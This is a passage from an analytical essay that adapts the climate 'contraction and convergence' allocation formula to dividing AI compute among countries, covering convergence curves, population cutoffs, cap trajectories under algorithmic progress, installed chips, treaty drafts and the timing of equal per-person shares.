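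The exponential rule has a similar problem with dates. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner measure t at the end of each yearly step, whereas the Java Climate Model measures it at the beginning. With a = 4, that one-year difference raises the American share in 2031 from 53% to about 59.5%. Taken literally, the Java version also leaves the United States with nearly 9% in 2036 and completes convergence only in 2037. (Its default setting is 6, not 4, which would keep the American share at 71% halfway through.)

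The length of the step matters even more. AI hardware grows so fast that governments might prefer to issue allowances every quarter. If they kept a = 4 but took forty quarterly steps instead of ten annual ones, the American share in 2031 would be about 24% instead of 53%, because the formula would close part of the gap four times as often. With Wittmann and Wolfsteiner's linear weights, quarterly steps would bring it to 4.1%, so convergence would be practically complete halfway through the period. The Java Climate Model's linear rule gives 39.5% with any number of steps, as long as f is 1 divided by the number of steps left.

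For the same reason, the institute's advice on the value of a doesn't carry over. It wrote that a = 4 gives "an even balance", but it had in mind a transition from 2000 to 2045. With a = 4, the rule closes more than 70% of the gap by the halfway point of a transition with 45 annual steps, but only 31% by the halfway point of one with ten. Drafters could avoid this problem by printing the weight for every allocation period in the treaty instead of naming a curve.

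### Other curves, and two relatives

Wittmann and Wolfsteiner prove that the recursive and base-year versions can always produce the same path if population figures stay fixed. The equivalent base-year w is 1 minus the product of the fractions of the gap that each recursive step leaves. In 2031, w is 0.31 for the exponential rule with a = 4 and 0.85 for their recursive linear rule. Negotiators can therefore choose the simpler base-year version without giving up any path they might want.

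The weight w can follow any path that never falls and reaches 1 in the convergence year. If x is the fraction of the transition that has passed, w = x² delays the change and gives the United States 57% in 2031, while w = 1 − (1 − x)² brings it forward and gives 22%. A cubic curve, w = 3x² − 2x³, gives the same 39.5% in 2031 as the straight line but changes more slowly at the start and end. Replacing the square in the delaying curve with a very high power keeps the base-year shares almost until the end, and doing the same in the other curve imposes equal shares per person almost from the first year. Accepting the formula in principle therefore concedes little until the curve is agreed.

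Wittmann and Wolfsteiner's own Regensburg Formula ties the weight to the cap instead of the calendar. It mixes amounts rather than shares, and the weight is the fraction of the planned cut in the world total that has already happened. Suppose the cap in the four-region example falls from 100 units to 50. The American allocation then falls from 75 units to 2. For each unit the cap falls, the United States gives up 1.46 units, China 0.13 and the European Union 0.05, while the rest of the world gains 0.64.

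This makes each country's path easy to predict from the world's, but it also means that governments can't postpone the reduction without postponing convergence. The original formula keeps these decisions separate. If the cap in the convergence year is the same as in the base year, the weight is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Anyone who wants to equalize shares without reducing total compute would have to use another version.

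A further variant, Common but Differentiated Convergence, sets a threshold below the world average use per person, such as 95% of it. A country whose projected use is below the threshold receives that projected use, and countries above the threshold divide the remainder by contraction and convergence. If the rest of the world would have held 8 units out of 100 in 2027 without an agreement, it would get 8, whereas the standard formula would give it 11.9. Poorer countries would lose the surplus they could have sold, but nobody could accuse them of receiving allowances for data centres they have no plans to build.

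### When populations change

The examples so far keep population shares constant, but real shares change, and governments have some influence over them. A formula that allots more to larger populations might seem to reward governments for encouraging births. The Global Commons Institute expected people to read it that way, so it added a population cutoff year. The formula uses that year's population figures for all later years, so later growth doesn't increase a country's allowances. If the cutoff is 2030, a country with 50 million people that year still counts as having 50 million in 2040, whatever its actual population.

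The worry that equal per-person shares would reward countries for having more births looks weak for compute. At the world average of 2.4 H100 equivalents per thousand people, a million extra births would entitle a country to 2,400 more, which is negligible beside a single data centre with 500,000. Exaggerating the census would be much easier. Overstating a population of 1.4 billion by 1% would bring in about 34,000 H100 equivalents, and a cutoff year for population counts would not stop a government from exaggerating that year's count.

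Because of the cutoff, amounts per person become unequal again as populations change. As *Convergence formula* explains, a growing country has to divide a fixed share among more people, while a shrinking one divides its share among fewer. Voronoi's *Projected Population Change by Country (2025-2050)* (2026) shows UN projections in which China's population falls by 11% between 2025 and 2050 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's rises by 83%. If both countries had equal amounts per person on 2025 figures and their shares then stayed fixed, China would be entitled to about twice as much per person as the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 2050.

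The gap keeps widening after that. According to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024), the UN expects China to have 633 million of the world's roughly 10.2 billion people in 2100. That is about 6%, so a frozen 17% share would entitle China to 2.7 times the world average per person.

Population shares change little over a ten-year transition, so a population cutoff in the convergence year would hardly affect the path in the table, but it would determine countries' shares afterwards. The countries that lose from a permanent cutoff are mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, where few people have much compute today and where the UN expects almost all of the world's net population growth to 2050. Excluding that growth undermines the case for equal shares. A treaty could update the population figures every ten years or so, which would leave governments little to gain from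 short-term manipulation.

The sources describe the cutoff slightly differently. Bows and Anderson present it as an assumption that population stabilises. The institute's annex states that it assumes nothing about future populations and freezes the figures only for allocation. In the 2003 design notes, the cutoff is the convergence year by default, but the user can choose another, such as the start year.

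### The institute's spreadsheet

CCOptions is a free Excel workbook that turns these rules into annual emissions allowances for about 200 countries, or for six regions in a faster version. The user enters settings and the workbook redraws the graphs. It first calculates the world total for each year, then divides it among the countries or regions.

The formula models the world's total emissions, z, in year y as a smooth curve with five unknown coefficients, z = k + ly + my² + ny³ + py⁴. Five conditions determine the coefficients: the level and growth rate of emissions in the start year, the level and rate of change in a later "contraction year", and the total emitted from 1990 to 2100. The 1998 version sets aside 50 billion tonnes of carbon for deforestation before dividing emissions among countries. The institute planned to treat fuel for international flights and shipping the same way,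 as a global overhead not assigned to any country. An agreement on compute could likewise set aside capacity for shared research facilities.

The preset values changed over the years. In 1998 the institute used the exponential curve and a convergence year of 2045. In version 5.5, according to *How to use the CCOptions workbook (v5.5)*, the workbook came with a straight line and a convergence year of 2030. These are the main settings in that version, with the nearest equivalents for compute:

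| Setting | Preset value | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence year | 2030 | The same |
| Population cutoff year | 2030 | The same |
| Straight line or exponential | Straight line | The same |
| Growth in the first year | 1.5% | Growth of the world's AI chips, recently about 230% a year |
| Contraction year | 2100 | The year when the cap reaches its target |
| Level in the contraction year | 40% of 1995 emissions | The target cap as a percentage of base-year compute |
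| Rate of decline in that year | 1% | The same, if the cap is still falling |
| Total over 110 years | 590 billion tonnes of carbon | Total FLOP over the period |
| Concentration of CO₂ | 450 parts per million | None |

Bows and Anderson, climate researchers at the University of Manchester, call the aim of CCOptions laudable but judge the workbook "unnecessarily ambitious" and potentially misleading to anyone who doesn't know the subject well. One of their complaints is that users must enter two numbers that depend on each other, the total for the whole period and the level in the contraction year. If the level is too low for the total, emissions fall to it and then rise again, and if it is too high, they dip before the contraction year and climb back to it. An expert would recognise these shapes as a quirk of the curve, but a minister's adviser might mistake them for a policy recommendation.

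Their more serious objection is to the estimates of carbon dioxide concentrations and temperatures. CCOptions calculates these using equations that contain no physics, which its designers fitted statistically to the results of other models. The fit is good at 450 parts per million and worse at higher levels. For a target of 550 parts per million, the research behind the workbook allows about 800 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100, once it includes the effect of warming on forests, soils and oceans. CCOptions allows only about 700 to 730 billion, so it exaggerates the cuts each country must make. It also assumes that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere warms the world by 2.5°C, whereas the model it imitates uses 3°C.

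Nearly all of this criticism is about how CCOptions derives the world total and its effect on the climate. Bows and Anderson also criticize some of the data behind the national figures, such as emissions before 1979, which in a few cases differ from the original database by more than 50%. But they don't object to the arithmetic of convergence, and they like that the workbook gives results for individual countries and keeps its calculations visible. They suggest a replacement should take the world total from proper climate models and simply divide it among countries.

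That advice is harder to follow for compute. The settings that govern the division carry over, and anyone could rebuild that half of CCOptions for H100 equivalents in an afternoon. The growth setting carries over in principle, but a smooth curve that starts at 230% growth a year would keep rising steeply before it could turn down. The last two rows of the table are the main difficulty. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so climate scientists can translate a total in tonnes into a concentration and then into degrees of warming. Nobody has a comparable model that translates a total in FLOP into a level of danger, so negotiators would have to choose the cap on other grounds.

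## Should the world total shrink, stay level or grow?

The climate version of the formula needs a shrinking total because carbon dioxide accumulates. Forests and oceans absorb part of each year's emissions, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends roughly on the sum of everything people have emitted. A limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on that sum. If the world can emit only 1,000 more units and now emits 100 a year, it will reach the limit in ten years if emissions stay level, or in twenty if they fall in a straight line to zero. Negotiators can argue about the size of the limit, but emissions must eventually fall under any limit they choose.

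Compute has no equivalent of the carbon budget, because a finished calculation leaves nothing that would make next year's calculations more harmful. Emissions from a data centre's power supply do build up, but they belong in a climate treaty. Compute does, however, leave behind trained models, better methods and the chips themselves.

Models are the most worrying of these. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. Developers save many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A dangerous model would therefore resemble carbon dioxide in that it would remain a problem after the activity that produced it had stopped. But the danger doesn't depend on total compute. One run of 10²⁷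 FLOP might produce such a model, while a million runs of 10²¹ FLOP, which use the same compute, might not. That is a reason to limit the size of runs rather than total compute.

The best argument for contraction starts from the fact that better training methods are permanent. Once researchers publish a more efficient way to train models, everyone can do more with the same compute, and no treaty can make people forget the method.

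### How a level cap lets capabilities rise

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If algorithms improve about threefold a year, training it in 2024 would take only about 1,000. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date, so at that rate a cap that stays level in FLOP lets effective compute triple every year.

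Researchers agree that algorithmic progress is fast but not on how fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post that gives its author's personal view, puts the rate at about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, sixtyfold, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher and colleagues also work. MIRI's researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development.

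The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. One method measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen. Each trend is based on only a handful of models, and a few give absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. Another method fits one statistical model to all the data, but may assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any moment. The Epoch AI post's author once made that assumption, and a critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published rate.

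MIRI's figure comes from the first method. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, its author considers whether compute-hungry models such as Grok drive the result, and notes that several capability levels without those models still show falls of 16- to 26-fold a year. However, MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, which they can do by training on a stronger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. If a treaty stopped anyone from building stronger models, developers would have nothing new to copy, so progress under a cap would probably be slower than sixtyfold.

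The next table uses threefold as the central case. The second column shows effective compute if the physical cap stays at 100 units. The other columns show how far the cap would have to fall to keep effective compute at 100.

| Years | Effective compute under a level cap, methods improving 3× a year | Cap needed if methods improve 2× a year | Cap needed at 3× | Cap needed at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
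| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 50 | 33 | 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 12.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.001 |

If the world started with 20 million H100 equivalents, the threefold rate would leave about 82,000 after five years and 339 after ten. The tenfold rate would leave 200 after five years. Either rate would require a larger percentage cut in the first year than the preset path in the Global Commons Institute's workbook made by 2100, when emissions reached 40% of their 1995 level.

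Such a schedule would also be wrong from the start if negotiators misjudged the rate. If they planned for threefold progress a year and the true rate was tenfold, effective compute would still grow about 400-fold in five years. If the true rate was twofold, the total would end up almost eight times smaller than necessary over the same period. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

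A cap might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains may come from training on a larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced was about 6-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶, so developers gained more from the same invention as they used more compute. If they had to stop scaling up, some of those gains would stop too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs 100,000 times larger. According to Epoch AI's post, models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

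Progress could also speed up. Globaia summarizes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. This strengthens the case for limiting total compute rather than just training compute, because AI systems that help with research use compute while they run. If only training runs were limited, that compute could still be used to find ways around the limit.

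### What a smaller stock of chips would and wouldn't prevent

A cap on the world total is a clumsy way to prevent a particular training run. At half their rated speed, 20 million H100 equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 seconds. To make a run of that size impossible even over a whole year, governments would have to cut the world total to about 63 H100s. Under a level cap, a developer with enough money could still make its runs far larger by moving chips from other work, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size that the largest are now approaching, uses roughly 0.3% of what the world's chips could do in a year.

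A smaller stock has two safety advantages that don't depend on algorithmic progress. The first is that inspectors always miss some chips, and the same percentage of a smaller stock leaves fewer hidden, which matters more than the percentage itself. If inspectors miss 1% of 20 million H100 equivalents, somebody has 200,000 hidden chips, which could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about four months at half their peak speed. If the total grows 19-fold and inspectors still miss 1%, the hidden chips could do it in about six days.

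A smaller total would also give other countries more time to react if one broke an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with a large stock of chips could build dangerous AI before others could intervene. If governments scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips running under supervision so that people can go on using existing AI.

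Convergence would make the inspectors' job harder, since it would move chips from one country to about 165. Barnett would rather keep them in a few large data centres and let everyone else rent access over the internet. Governments could reconcile this with equal shares if entitlements covered the use of chips in any country, but poorer countries would then depend on the host countries not to cut them off.

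### Two treaty drafts that limit training

Miotti's draft treaty sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments. A separate clause would ban human-level AI, however little compute it takes.

Signatories would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expects them to lower as methods improve. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency with the power to adjust both limits. The agency could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The draft doesn't specify how fast the limits should fall or what evidence would be compelling.

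Scher and colleagues would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The limits could be changed, and the council is meant to be small so that it can change them quickly. Before ending the restrictions, world leaders might require a field of safety research that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

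Both drafts have to deal with algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after five years what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Miotti would lower the limits. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more capable general-purpose AI, checking compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They say they dislike restricting research but think the alternative is worse, because the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall by two-thirds each year until governments were policing home computers.

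Neither draft divides a world total among countries. The plan by Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility, but it would not limit how many of these facilities a country could have. The number of chips could therefore grow even under a complete halt to more capable AI, as long as the chips only ran existing models or trained small ones.

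### Reasons to let the total stay level or grow

The main reason to allow growth is that most AI compute doesn't go into the training runs that worry people. The five leading developers together use less than half of it, and some of that goes to experiments and answering users' requests. A cap that shrank the whole stock would therefore mostly restrict other work, such as running existing models.

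Those users already want more than they can get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. A level cap would make the shortage worse, and people in poorer countries would presumably be the first unable to afford the best models.

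Efficiency would make up for some of the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that continued for five years, a level stock could support 17 times as much. But some of the improvement comes from newer chips, which could only replace old ones under a level cap.

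Poorer countries have a more direct objection to a low total. To give everyone as much compute as Americans have now, companies would have to make about 17 times as many chips as they have sold so far. If hospitals and schools in Nigeria are to have as much computing as those in Ohio, either the world total must be much larger or those in Ohio must manage with very little.

Safety research also needs compute. Researchers have to run models to test and study them, and they may have to train some to compare methods. Scher and colleagues want years of successful research before any restrictions end, so steep contraction could prolong the restrictions by depriving researchers of hardware. Negotiators could avoid this by setting aside some capacity before dividing the rest, as the Global Commons Institute did for deforestation. They would then have to decide which work counts as safety research,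 and every developer would have a reason to describe its own work that way.

Without an agreement, the total will also grow, though growth seems to be slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the more recent figure is 2.6-fold. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Europe 2031 forecasts a further slowdown, to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, because manufacturers can't get enough of the machines that make advanced chips. It still forecasts that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. A level cap would therefore be a drastic restriction, though it sounds like a compromise between growth and contraction.

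### What each region would receive

A country ends the transition with at least as much as it started with if

cap in the convergence year ÷ cap in the base year ≥ base-year share ÷ population share

For the United States in the four-region example, the right-hand side is 75% divided by 4%, or 18.75, so the cap has to grow about 19-fold. For the rest of the world, it is 5% divided by 74%, or 0.068, so the cap can fall by up to 93%. The table starts from a world total of 100 units in 2026 and uses 2036 as the convergence year.

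| | 2026 | 2036, cap falls 20% a year | 2036, level cap | 2036, cap grows 18.75-fold | Smallest 2036 cap that avoids a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 0.4 | 4 | 75 | 1,875 |
| China | 15 | 1.8 | 17 | 319 | 88 |
| European Union | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 94 | 100 |
| Rest of the world | 5 | 7.9 | 74 | 1,388 | 6.8 |
| World | 100 | 10.7 | 100 | 1,875 | |

Under a level cap, the United States loses about 95% of its compute. The European Union's compute changes by the same percentage as the world total. China's share grows slightly, so it loses compute only if the total shrinks by more than 12%.

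The 19-fold condition requires growth of only 34% a year for ten years. But on this path the American allocation rises from 75 units to a peak of 197 in 2033, because at first the cap grows faster than the American share falls. It then drops back to 75 in three years, a cut of 62%. American companies would have to stop expanding well before the peak or build data centres that they could use for only a few years.

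If the world total followed Europe 2031's forecast and kept growing 1.25-fold a year after 2031, it would pass 19 times its current level in 2033 and reach about 1,130 gigawatts in 2036. The American share of 4% would then be about 45 gigawatts, twice what the United States has now. If the United States instead kept the share of nearly 70% that Europe 2031 expects for 2031, it would have about 790. A cap that follows the forecast would therefore spare the United States an absolute reduction, but American companies would still have about 94% less compute than without the agreement. Such a cap also wouldn't restrain the total, so the agreement would only redistribute compute.

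Under a shrinking cap, poorer countries' allocations can rise and then fall. If the cap falls 20% a year, the rest of the world's allocation rises from 5 units to 13.4 in 2030, then falls to 7.9 in 2036. If the cap keeps falling at that rate, the allocation is below its starting level by 2039, although the rest of the world is still entitled to 74% of the total. Unless poorer countries had sold their allowances, they would have built data centres in the 2020s and then had to shut them in the 2030s.

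The cap can fall faster early in the transition than late in it without reducing poorer countries' allocations. In the first year, the rest of the world's share rises from 5% to 11.9%, so its allocation grows unless the cap falls by more than 58%. In the last year, its share rises only from 67.1% to 74%, so its allocation shrinks if the cap falls by more than about 9%. Offsetting threefold annual algorithmic progress would require cutting the cap by 67% a year, and the rest of the world would lose compute from the first year. It would have 4 units in 2027, 2.1 in 2028 and 0.16 in 2031.

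In these figures, the rest of the world counts as one country. A country with 1% of the world's population and 0.01% of its compute would gain compute even if the world total fell by 98%.

### Which compute the cap should cover

A cap on all AI chips is the easiest to check, but it restricts harmless work as much as dangerous work. A cap on frontier training alone would not affect most users, but inspectors would have to distinguish training from running finished models. Barnett reports that the technology for doing this using the chips themselves is at an early stage and would have to withstand attacks by governments. A training cap would also miss gains made after training, since some models become more capable when they have longer to work on a problem.

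If countries couldn't trade or save their allowances, equal shares per person of a total for training would limit the size of most countries' runs according to population rather than how dangerous the runs are. If the world total were 10²⁸ FLOP of frontier training a year, the United States would be entitled to 4 × 10²⁶ after convergence, which isn't enough for a single run of 10²⁷. A country of 50 million people would be entitled to about 6 × 10²⁵, while China could carry out one run of 10²⁷ a year. If countries could trade, one company could buy enough for an enormous run, and most small countries would have little use for their allowances except to sell them.

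Governments could also review the cap regularly and adjust it to the measured risk, so they wouldn't need to predict algorithmic progress ten years ahead. But Barnett warns that nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before its developers train it, and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. If governments wait for clear evidence of danger, it may come from a model they can no longer delete. A review makes more sense if the limit starts low and rises with evidence of safety, as in both treaty drafts.

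That approach suits a ceiling on training runs better than a total. Companies need years to plan a data centre, and a poorer country can't plan one if it knows its percentage but not the amount. A treaty could fix the total and the shares well in advance, and leave the ceiling on individual runs to an annual review. The ceiling would deal with dangerous models and could fall as methods improved, while the total would only have to be large enough for everyone to use the models that governments considered safe. For anyone who accepts this arrangement, the only remaining arguments for shrinking the total concern hidden chips and the time needed to rebuild.

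### Chips that are already installed

Negotiators would have to decide which chips count as installed before they could apply any cap. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if chips took three months to go into service, and 12 million if they took six. A cap that covered only operating chips could therefore exclude up to 8 million that were still in warehouses and on building sites when the agreement took effect.

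If the world total shrank only as old chips wore out, it would shrink slowly at first. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* points out that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's compute. If the stock has tripled every year and each chip lasts five years, less than 1% of it will wear out in the next year. If factories stopped making AI chips, 89% of the stock would still be working after three years, 67% after four and none after five.

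This matters even if the cap stays level, because the American allocation has to shrink while American chips are still new. On the same assumptions, and if American companies bought no new chips at all, the two would compare as follows:

| | US allocation, as a percentage of 2026 | US chips from 2026 still working |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 91% | 99% |
| 2028 | 81% | 97% |
| 2029 | 72% | 89% |
| 2030 | 62% | 67% |
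| 2031 | 53% | 0% |

For the first four years, the United States would have more working chips than it was allowed to use. It could buy allowances from other countries, ship the extra chips abroad or switch them off. From 2031 its working chips would no longer exceed its allowance, and American companies could buy new chips again. By the convergence year, none of the chips from 2026 would be left, so convergence over ten years depends mainly on which countries receive new chips.

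Switching chips off is the most expensive of these choices, and it is hard to make credible. Barnett treats it as a last resort for governments that don't trust each other's monitoring. They would disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. A cap on FLOP would leave idle chips in place, and a government could reconnect them in a crisis. A cap on hardware would require owners to destroy or export those chips. If the world total shrank threefold a year, that would apply to more than 13 million H100 equivalents in the first year.

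A little growth would avoid most of this waste. If the cap rose by 10% a year, the United States could use all of its existing chips until they wore out, although it would have almost no room for new ones in the first year.

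## In which year should the shares become equal?

A later convergence year would let American companies use more of their existing chips until they wear out, but it would keep the shares unequal for longer. The same trade-off exists for carbon. The Garnaut Climate Change Review's *C&C in Garnaut Report* calls the convergence date "the main equity lever", because a later date favours countries whose emissions per person start above the world average over those that start below it.

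### The dates in climate proposals

Most climate proposals set the convergence date at 2050. In June 2000, Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended that the UK cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 60% by 2050, as its part in a global agreement with that convergence date and a ceiling of 550 parts per million. *Per capita emissions of nations should converge by 2050, says UK commission*, from India's Centre for Science and Environment, reports that the commission accepted equal entitlements per person but proposed a transition because they could not take effect immediately. *Long-term Reductions in Greenhouse Gas Emissions in the UK* (2002), from the British government's Inter-departmental Analysts Group, calculates that the same path would require cuts of around 80% from the United States and 53% from the European Union. The British government had not agreed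 to the approach at that point.

Garnaut also used 2050. A commentary in Crikey, an Australian news site, objected that a straight line to 2050 would let rich Australians keep polluting more than everyone else until then. Australia's official climate adviser, the Climate Change Authority, still kept the date. Its *Sharing the global emissions budget* (2014) explains that 2050 balances the feasibility of the transition against the goal of equal rights, and that a shorter transition would leave countries like Australia with smaller budgets.

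REMIND, a computer model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, sets the year to 2050 in its code and increases the population weight in a straight line from 2020. A Dutch study published by PBL compared 2050 with 2100. The Global Commons Institute's workbook has an earlier default of 2030, but users can enter any year up to 2100, according to *How to use the CCOptions workbook (v5.5)*.

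The Royal Commission and REMIND both use 2050, which allows fifty years for the transition in the first case and thirty in the second. If the date had come from an estimate of how long countries need to adjust, a later start should have meant a later date. 2050 looks more like a round number that sounded ambitious but possible, which is a poor reason to use it for AI compute.

Many developing countries wanted rich ones to answer for their past emissions, which the formula ignores. In June 2009 remarks that the Global Commons Institute reprints, Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, said that speeding up convergence relative to contraction was one way for them to do so.

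In the two-country example, if A and B still cut their combined emissions over twenty years but reach equal shares per person after ten, B receives about 956 units over the whole period instead of 736. The extra 220 units equal almost three years of A's original emissions. Whether that settles the debt depends on how much A emitted beforehand, which the formula doesn't include.

Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's climate advisory committee, agreed with members of parliament in March 2009 that faster contraction would require faster convergence. Negotiators had always assumed that developing countries could increase their emissions for a while, and faster contraction leaves less time for that.

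The same is true of compute. If the cap falls by two thirds a year, a four-year transition lets the rest of the world's allocation rise from 5 units to 7.4 in the first year, before it falls to 4.4 in the second. At that rate, any transition longer than six years immediately reduces the allocation of the countries that have least.

### What the date does to the shares

In the four-region example, the American share of the cap falls in a straight line from 75% in 2026 to 4% in the convergence year. The next table shows that share for three possible convergence years.

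| US share of the cap in | Equal in 2030 | Equal in 2036 | Equal in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 39.5% | 60.8% | 69.1% |
| 2030 | 4% | 46.6% | 63.2% |
| 2034 | 4% | 18.2% | 51.3% |
| 2047 | 4% | 4% | 12.9% |

Nearly all of the share the United States gives up goes to the rest of the world, whose share in 2030 would be 74%, 32.6% or 16.5%, depending on the year chosen for equal shares. On these figures, the choice of year barely changes the shares of the European Union and China.

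If the global cap stays constant, each year that convergence is delayed gives the United States extra compute equal to 35.5% of the world's annual total. The American share starts 71 percentage points above the country's share of world population and falls steadily to match it, so the average excess is half of 71 points. Moving the convergence year from 2036 to 2050 would therefore give the United States extra compute equal to about five years of the world's total.

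The timing of a country's share matters more for compute than for carbon, where the total over the years is what counts. A large share of compute is worth less in a year when little happens than in a year when somebody builds a system that changes what every other country can do. Someone choosing the date therefore has to estimate when such a system might be built.

### The case for an early date

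Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than power stations. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter on computing infrastructure and development, notes that organisations that own their AI hardware need "frequent hardware refresh cycles" because innovation is rapid. A coal-fired power station can run for forty years or more, so a climate agreement that converged in ten years would force owners to close many plants early. If chips last five years, a ten-year transition covers two generations of them.

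American companies would have to idle more working hardware if the shares became equal sooner. With a level cap and the same assumptions as before, including a five-year life for each chip, equal shares in 2030 would leave about 54% of the remaining working life of America's 2026 chips outside the American allowance. The figure is 13% for 2036 and 3% for 2050.

The result depends heavily on how long chips last. If they last eight years instead of five, the figure for 2036 rises from 13% to 33%. Buildings, substations and grid connections last even longer. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If that total stayed the same, the United States would have 22.5 gigawatts now but be entitled to use only 1.2 after convergence. The owners of the rest would have to find another use for the buildings and the electricity.

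The other argument for an early date is that AI may advance so quickly that equality in 2050 comes too late to matter. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also be capable of exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He has since become a little more confident about minimal AGI, putting the chance before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If minimal AGI arrives around then, his timeline would put full AGI in the early 2030s.

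His colleague Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

An outside panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer in April and May was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events).

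Part of this disagreement is about definitions. An agent could handle most people's ordinary mental work in 2027 and still be worse than the best tenth of tax lawyers for years, so Legg's forecast of minimal AGI is compatible with the panel's forecast. Full AGI is closer to the panel's milestone, and the gap of about fifteen years between those two forecasts looks like a real disagreement.

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd scored predictions against the previous eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years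 also took one to three times as long as predicted, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Eighteen months is limited evidence for this projection, but it suggests that a convergence year of 2050 is risky.

Even 2030 might be too late. If the decisive advance came in 2028, halfway through a four-year transition, the United States would still have about 40% of the world's compute, a much larger share than its population warrants. Negotiators could choose a different curve to bring some of the change forward, but hardly all of it.

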